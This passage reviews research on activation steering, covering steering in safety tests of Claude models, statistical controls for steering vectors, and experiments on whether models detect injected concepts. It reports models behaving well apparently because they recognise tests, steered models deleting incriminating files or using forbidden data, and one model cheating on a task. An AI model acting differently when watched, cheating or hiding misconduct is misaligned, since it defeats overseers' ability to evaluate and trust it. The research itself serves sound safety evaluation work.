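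The diffusion model does act on the activation, but it treats each token position separately and does not take the prompt into account. It can move a steered state towards one that is typical of web text but would never occur at this point in this text. A patch can also be close to natural activations and still work through the wrong mechanism, as the planted pathways showed.

The weekday experiment is also limited because it intervenes at layer 28, near the end of the model. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have already computed the day. Moving around the loop at that layer changes the answer the model is about to give, but it does not show that the model adds days by moving around a loop. The researchers leave interventions on intermediate steps to future work.

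Fitting such a curve also requires labelled examples and a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to grids that a model learns from its prompt and to a small video model that predicts a car's position, but all these concepts have a simple, known layout. They have not tested refusal or sycophancy, and nobody knows whether those concepts have a curve or what it should look like.

Activations can also be natural when they lie off the fitted curve. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked a larger Llama model to add as many as 20 days, the activations formed several loops, and the model's answers were less certain on the loops for larger additions. A single loop through the averages leaves out this variation. Forcing activations back onto that loop could remove the model's uncertainty, which a researcher may want to study.

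The diffusion correction carries a similar risk because it fills in what is common in web text and so may treat a rare but genuine state as an error. If a steering effect disappears after correction, it may have been an artifact, or the correction may have removed a real signal. One control is to apply the same correction to natural activations that express the concept. If the concept disappears there too, the correction is too strong for us to tell the two explanations apart.

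## Steering in safety tests

AI developers steer their own models in safety tests, mainly because models have become good at recognising tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass, so developers subtract vectors associated with test awareness and check whether the behaviour gets worse. Any misconduct then comes from an altered model, but the developer wants to know how the unaltered model behaves.

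### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes such a test. Researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave for its own benefit, for example by deleting incriminating files while nobody was logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in over 80% of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

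The researchers then chose 14 vectors that might represent test awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted each vector from the activations at every token position. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly degrading the text, and discarded garbled transcripts.

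| Condition | Mentions of being tested | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unsteered | over 80% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, minus a test-awareness vector | fewer with every vector | up to 8–9%, mostly 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered with one of ten random SAE features | slightly fewer | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, the previous model, unsteered | not given | about 11% |

On 50 prompts that tempt the model to sabotage research, steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few, but on a set of prompts about financial crimes the number stayed at zero. Steering had a larger effect on a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training than on the final model.

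### A hidden disposition or a disturbed model

Steering may have revealed a disposition to misbehave. If Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, removing that recognition shows what it might do in a real situation that doesn't look like a test. Alternatively, the vectors may have caused the misconduct by disturbing the model.

The random features are evidence against the simplest version of the second reading, that any strong steering makes the model misbehave. But their length matched only that of the SAE features. The four paired-prompt vectors varied in length, so the random features aren't a proper control for them. Random features also caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing, and they may have disturbed the model less in general.

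The transcripts give mixed evidence on whether steering degraded the model's reasoning. In one, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing the deletion. An unsteered model that misbehaves in these scenarios usually discusses what it is doing. Anthropic suggests that steering may have pushed the model into taking every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning. In another transcript, the steered model wrote that using certain data would violate a policy, then used it anyway to improve its results. Degraded reasoning is a less natural explanation for that behavior.

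A vector meant to represent test awareness may also include a tendency towards ethical behaviour. If it does, subtracting it will cause misconduct even in a model that would behave well if it didn't notice the test. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because neither the paired prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct. Steering might also hide test awareness without removing it. A commenter discussing a similar test on a later model pointed out that steering might make a model less willing to say controversial things, in which case it could mention testing less while being just as aware of it.

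Steering has had different effects on later models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering Claude Opus 4.5 again made it mention tests less often but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had changed the training, and Hua guesses that the new model relied less on the thought of being tested to remind it to do the right thing.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes another such test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, steering made the model more cooperative with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5, steering had also mostly produced passive compliance with harmful requests. Neither result suggests a concealed harmful goal. Greater compliance could mean that test awareness normally supports refusal, or that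 steering weakens refusal in general.

In November 2026, cheema examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, a judge using readings of its internal state linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

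### No prompt reproduces the steered state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost surely no text could put a model in the state that steering produces.

Let r′ be the model's natural activation at some token of another prompt, r the activation in the steered run just before the vector is added, and v the vector. The other prompt reproduces the steered state only if

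g = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖² = 0.

The proof treats g as a function of the model's weights:

1. If the model's nonlinear units are smooth enough, g is real-analytic, meaning that around every point it equals its own Taylor series.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, as a curve has zero area.
3. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights for which g is positive. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings, including for vectors computed as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts.
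4. Weights drawn at random therefore have probability zero of producing a match. An earlier proof that different prompts give different activations also covers models trained for a finite number of steps, and Mishra and colleagues rely on it to extend their result to trained models.

There are only countably many prompts, so the chance that any of them matches is still zero. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the two runs will almost surely differ at the next.

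This theorem is weaker than it may sound because it doesn't distinguish drastic interventions from negligible ones. Suppose the natural states were the whole numbers on a line. If we shift one of them by a randomly chosen amount, the chance of landing exactly on another whole number is zero, whether the shift is about 1,000 or about a billionth. Similarly, a steering vector far too weak to change a single answer would also produce states that no prompt reproduces. As with other interventions, the important question is how later layers respond to the steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close that state is to natural ones to future work.

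Their experiments address distance more directly. They used three models with up to about a billion parameters, and two vectors that affect refusal and personality. The first experiment used an algorithm called SipIt to recover text from activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time, and the nearest candidates were far from matching.

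When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and running that prompt produced unsteered behaviour. So the steered states were not close to those of any other prompt of the same length that would explain the new behaviour. A longer prompt might supply the missing context, but the method can't search longer prompts.

The second experiment used longer prompts. Before each test question, the researchers inserted up to 64 example questions, answered the way the steered model answers them. With 32 or 64 examples, the model's behaviour shifted in the same direction as under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the researchers added examples. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering reach a similar result by different means.

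Distance alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a long prefix changes activations in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation controls the answer and the second records how much text came before. The unsteered state is (0, 0), the steered state is (1, 0), and the state after 64 examples is (1, 5). The examples change the first coordinate exactly as steering does, but the resulting state is five times as far from the steered state as the unsteered state is. Comparing with 64 unrelated examples would show how much of the distance comes from the length of the prefix.

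*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) offers an account in which the two methods change the same quantity, the model's degree of belief in a concept. Steering changes the prior belief, and examples add evidence. In a simplified version,

log odds = prior + effect of steering + evidence from examples.

If the prior log odds are −4 and each example adds 0.5, eight examples bring the log odds to 0, which raises the probability from about 2% to 50%. If steering adds 2, four examples are enough to reach 50%.

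Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction, but object that steering and prompting produce different internal states. Both claims can be true, since many different activations could correspond to the same degree of belief. If the account is right, steering would be informative about natural behaviour even though no prompt exactly reproduces the steered state. But a formula can predict a model's outputs correctly even if the model computes them differently, as patches through hidden pathways showed.

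The same paper gives more practical evidence that steering and prompting can differ, comparing how often steering and a prompt-only method overcome refusal in seven models. In six, the prompt-only method succeeded 77 to nearly 100% of the time and steering 98 to 100%. In the seventh, whose training had made it more robust, the prompt-only method never worked and steering worked 91% of the time. A developer who used the steering result to estimate the risk from users' prompts would have greatly overestimated it for that model.

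### What to compare a steering vector with

Steering experiments usually use random vectors of equal length as controls. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain in *SteerCheck* that these controls are weak because almost every random vector is nearly at right angles to the vector under test. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a fixed vector and a random one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.014 when d is 5,000. Outperforming random vectors therefore shows that the direction matters, but not that the intended concept is responsible, because many other directions might work equally well.

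Equal length also doesn't mean equal disturbance. For a small push of strength c along a direction v, the change in the model's output, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

KL ≈ ½c²(vᵀFv),

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If vᵀFv is 1 for the steering vector and 0.01 for a random one, equal lengths give the steering vector 100 times the KL divergence. The random vector would have to be ten times as long to disturb the output equally.

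The SteerCheck protocol therefore matches vectors by off-target KL, the average change they cause on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. Luo and colleagues scaled each vector until this was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at its effect on the behaviour. They then compared the steering vector with three families of 320 vectors each:

- **Isotropic** vectors point in completely random directions.
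- **PCA** vectors are random combinations of the eight directions in which activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomised** vectors come from the same pairs of prompts as the real one. The real vector is the average difference between the positive and negative prompt in each pair. Here, a coin toss decides which way round to take each difference.

Their main audit tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false claims. The vector raised the model's preference for the right option by an average of 4.23 logits over 128 items.

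| Family | Effect exceeded by 5% of the family | Vectors that beat 4.23 | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector passed the comparison of average effects against the first two families but failed against the sign-randomised family, where the corrected p-value was 0.016 and the preregistered limit was 0.01. The protocol also requires a vector to do well on the items it helps least, and the real vector failed this requirement against all three families. Luo and colleagues don't know how sensitive the second requirement is, so they say that they did not establish specificity, not that the vector is unspecific.

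The sign-randomised family has a problem of its own. All four vectors that beat the real one had a cosine similarity above 0.80 to it, so they were close to being the same vector. Tossing coins cancels much of the average difference but leaves a remainder, and matching the KL scales that remainder up again. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the direction of the average difference, the typical size of the cosine is roughly

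A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Isotropic vectors are thus too unlike the real vector to be a demanding control, and sign-randomised ones are often too similar. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines along with the p-value.

Among all 960 vectors, those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and isotropic ones averaged 26.5%. Reversing the real vector changed the effect to −3.90, which a general disturbance would not explain. So the direction matters, but many fairly different directions produce most of the same effect. These results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model. The standard is attainable, since a vector that makes a model continue English text in French met it in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

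In perhaps the most useful check in the audit, which used no random vectors, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. The vector improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. The vector had seemed to promote truthfulness, but it had largely made the models contradict the user.

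The Sonnet 4.5 test would benefit from both kinds of control. Anthropic could scale the random features until they changed the output on neutral prompts as much as the test-awareness vectors did, and then count the misaligned actions again. It could also add scenarios that offer a pointless but harmless action, to test whether steering makes the model take any action available to it. If the steered model took those actions too, its deletion of files would be weak evidence about its ethics.

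### Agreement with unsteered runs

Researchers can check whether a relationship is an artifact of steering by looking for it in activations from runs without steering. Anthropic did this with an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final model mentioned tests too often to leave enough cases for comparison. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four test-awareness features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. Activations from the prompt alone still predicted misalignment, but even more weakly. This suggests that the features play a small role in natural behaviour.

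*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reports stronger agreement between steered and unsteered results. The researchers studied models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. They compared SAE feature activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature associated with a toxic persona. Steering with this feature made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and steering against it reduced such answers in a misaligned model. In unsteered runs, the feature's activity separated misaligned models from aligned ones.

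Either finding alone would leave an obvious alternative explanation. The steering effect could come from an unnatural state, and the difference in activity could be a by-product of misalignment that does not influence the answers. It would be quite a coincidence if both explanations were true of the same feature. But a search for features that changed during fine-tuning will tend to find ones that separate the models used in the search, so separation of other models is better evidence. The steering strength should also be close to the natural difference in activity. If steering works only at many times that difference, as Shih and colleagues found for some task vectors, the natural difference may be too small to explain the behaviour.

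Hua and colleagues trained models to behave differently in tests and in deployment, so they knew what steering should reveal. Steering made the models show their deployment behaviour on prompts that would normally trigger the test behaviour. This shows that steering can reveal a real disposition. The experiment can't show how often steering produces misconduct in a model that has no such disposition, and a developer testing a new model doesn't know whether it has one.

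Researchers can also use the prompt to change a model's awareness of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it didn't alter any activations, so the drop can't be a steering artifact. However, it measures the effect of adding awareness, and a safety test needs to remove it. Telling the model that the situation is real may not remove it, because a suspicious model could take the assurance as another sign of a test.

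## Injected concepts and models' reports of them

Researchers usually hope that a model will process an altered activation as it would a natural one. Some now alter an activation and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. They are looking for a reaction to the unnatural state, which would be an artifact in other experiments.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told several Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To inject the concept "dust", Lindsey took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average activation for other words, and added the result to the residual stream at one layer. This was ordinary steering, applied until the end of the answer.

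An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. With nothing injected, none of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials. (Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

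The result depends heavily on injection strength, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. With weaker injections, the model typically denied noticing anything. With stronger ones, the concept dominated the answer. For example, after an injection of "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled.

At least four explanations could account for a correct answer:

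- The model has access to the particular state, so it registers that "dust" is active and reports that.
- The model detects that something is abnormal, without registering what.
- The injection pushes the model towards answering "yes" to any question.
- The concept leaks into the output, because steering towards "dust" makes the word "dust" more likely.

These can combine. A push towards "yes" together with leakage would produce "Yes, it's about dust" without any detection.

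### A push towards "yes"

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But this control can miss a general push toward "yes" on all questions. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 4 below the logit for "no" on the question about injected thoughts, and 12 below on "Can humans breathe underwater?" Raising the "yes" logit by 5 increases the probability of "yes" from 1.8% to 73% on the first question, but only from 0.0006% to 0.09% on the second.

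In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) compared logits instead, using Llama 3.1 8B. Once they corrected for the model's initial preference for "no", it seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But these injections raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The initial preference for "no" was 3.96 logits, so even the largest average shift left "no" ahead.

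A general push toward "yes" does not explain the results in larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in its uninjected runs (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Even when the models answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its usual value. Injection lowered this ratio when the models were asked simple factual questions.

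Lederman and Mahowald did find a narrower bias, towards "yes" on questions that resemble the experiment. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report one of its own. They therefore focused on layers and strengths where this happened less. In one such setting, Qwen still reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than either. But choosing layers and strengths by the contrast between Qwen's reports about itself and about another model favours the conclusion that the effect is real.

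*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected easily and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. For 23.3% of the pairs, both directions produced reports of an injection. A simple push toward "yes" along a fixed direction w cannot explain this, because if injecting v raises "yes" by w · v, injecting −v must lower it by the same amount.

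Other experiments ask models to locate the injected concept, so a model can't succeed just by answering "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. The same small Llama model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but this worked only for injections in early layers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues added "none" as an eleventh option and scored only the first token of the answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right position on 44 to 66% of injected trials, and picked "none" on 63 to 89% of trials without an injection. These rates are for concepts the researchers had chosen because the models located them well.

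### Detecting without naming

When a model names an injected concept, that is weak evidence that it detected the injection. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, a 2026 study of models that use Mamba layers, began the models' answers for them with a sentence saying that they detected a thought. The next word was the injected concept in 49 of 101 cases for one model and 93 of 99 for another. Neither model had to detect anything, because the study had already supplied the claim of detection.

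Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something happened and then guess the concept. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, 74.8% of its 4,733 guesses were "apple". If detection depended on the content, we would expect wrong guesses to resemble the injected concept.

Wrong guesses come only from trials where identification failed, so they can't show how the model found the right answer on other trials. Two other results suggest that continued steering gradually brings the right word into the text. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the injected concept appeared in answers much less often for injections at middle and later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 words for wrong ones.

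*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar separation in a vision-language model. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, adding a "yes" direction made the model report an injection more often but did not restore its ability to name the concept.

### Removing the injection before asking

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a vector only while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model about it, so its answer could not be a response to ongoing steering or to text it had written while steered. Any effect had to come through the keys and values stored for earlier tokens, which attention heads read when processing later tokens.

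With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of answering "yes" to the question about injection only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Random noise of the same length had almost no effect. But injection also shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, these shifts were larger than the shift on the question about injection.

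The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Because the answer was a number, a tendency to produce the concept's name would not help the model choose correctly. Reading the model's preferences from a late layer, they recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17. "Programming" was identified correctly 99.9% of the time, while "cats" and "bread" never were.

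This is the best evidence here for information about a particular concept. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that it may show only that the injected representation persists, not that the model recognises it as its own state. They recovered the most information with a prompt for which detection was at chance. They also removed the vector but left the stored keys and values altered, so the model was still reading from a state that its text alone would not have produced.

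### An alarm for unusual states

Lindsey suggests that a mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain the reports. In Lindsey's experiment, "a researcher altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel separated these two claims in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish prompting from injection.

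*Latent Introspection* reports evidence for the same conclusion. Falsely telling the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as correctly describing the injection.

Detecting an anomaly requires some sensitivity to internal states. But Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could reliably detect injections by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector's norm grew too large. Its reliability would not show that it understood what it reported.

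Macar and colleagues traced a more elaborate alarm in Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP layer as a set of candidate features, and found two groups:

1. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence carriers" respond to changes in different directions. Some are specific to a concept, while others respond to things like emphatic interjections.
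2. The evidence carriers suppress "gates" in later layers. The gates normally promote the answer "no", so suppressing them allows the model to report a thought.

When the researchers reset 200 gate features to their values from an uninjected run, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into an uninjected one made the model report a thought up to 25.1% of the time. After the reset, the model could still often name the concept (46.2%, down from 57.7%), which supports the view that it detects and names concepts through separate mechanisms.

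Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to create the ability to detect injected concepts. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Post-training also suppresses these reports. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%.

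The localisation experiments are hard to explain by a single alarm, which couldn't tell the model where the injection was. Zou and colleagues found one group of attention heads that controls whether the model reports a position and another that helps select which position it reports. They patched in the first group's outputs from an injection at one position and the second group's outputs from an injection at another. The models named the second group's position in 38 to 40% of trials and the first group's in only 3 to 5%. So these models can use some information about the change beyond its presence, though knowing its location is much less than knowing the content of a thought.

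### Matching the disturbance

If any abnormal state could trigger a report, random vectors should trigger one too. Lindsey found that the model reported nothing until random vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials. Zou and colleagues found that models located random vectors less often than chance. But these controls matched the vectors by length, and as *SteerCheck* explained for steering, a random vector usually disturbs the output less than a meaningful one of equal length. Concept vectors may therefore be easier to detect because they disturb the output more, not because they carry a concept.

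*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered activations in eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked each model whether anything had changed. It compared the answers with those from three controls: sham runs that left the activations alone, random changes chosen to disturb the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, and an unaltered copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

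Without fine-tuning for the task, no model's answers distinguished real interventions from sham ones. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The activations did contain the information, since a linear probe on them detected the intervention with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other. A model that Ferrara had fine-tuned for the task got all 200 of its test trials right, which shows that the scoring method could detect correct answers.

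This does not settle whether concept vectors are special. Impact matching is informative only if a model detects the real intervention, and none did. The matching also succeeded in only one model. In a second, the random changes had about 40% more effect than the real ones, and in the other six, Ferrara matched only the size of the changes. The interventions didn't represent any particular concept, either.

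The null result also depends on the method. Ferrara got it with Llama 3.1 8B, which located injected concepts well above chance in both localisation studies. Ferrara required answers in a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in the larger Qwen model.

### From injected states to natural ones

These experiments show that some models' answers depend on changes to their activations that the text doesn't reveal, and that neither a push towards answering "yes" nor leakage fully explains this dependence. The evidence that models register an injected concept as the content of their own state is much weaker.

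Reports about natural states are also hard to test, because in an ordinary run the text determines the activations, so a model can infer a correct report from the text. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did as well as the models. When the researchers chose a direction whose labels did not follow the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

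Injection rules out this shortcut by breaking the link between the text and the activations, but this also makes the state unnatural. A mechanism that detects when activations don't fit their context wouldn't respond to most ordinary inputs, so it couldn't supply the content of a report about, say, the model's uncertainty or its reasons for an answer.

Many gates in the Gemma circuit are active around negative answers in ordinary text, so the circuit isn't a hidden pathway like the planted units that are inactive on every natural prompt. The gates evidently do something in natural runs, but that doesn't mean they track the model's state there.

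In another experiment, which comes closer to natural behaviour, Lindsey forced Claude to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the earlier sentence, Claude more often said the word was intentional. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. Lindsey concludes that the model checks a word against its earlier intentions.

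Another possibility is that the injection makes the earlier sentence seem to be about bread, so the word fits better. The model could still repeat the sentence accurately, but that doesn't rule out a change in the sentence's apparent topic. A test without injection would measure how strongly the activations already represent each forced word and check whether this predicts which words the model accepts as its own, after controlling for how well each word fits the text.
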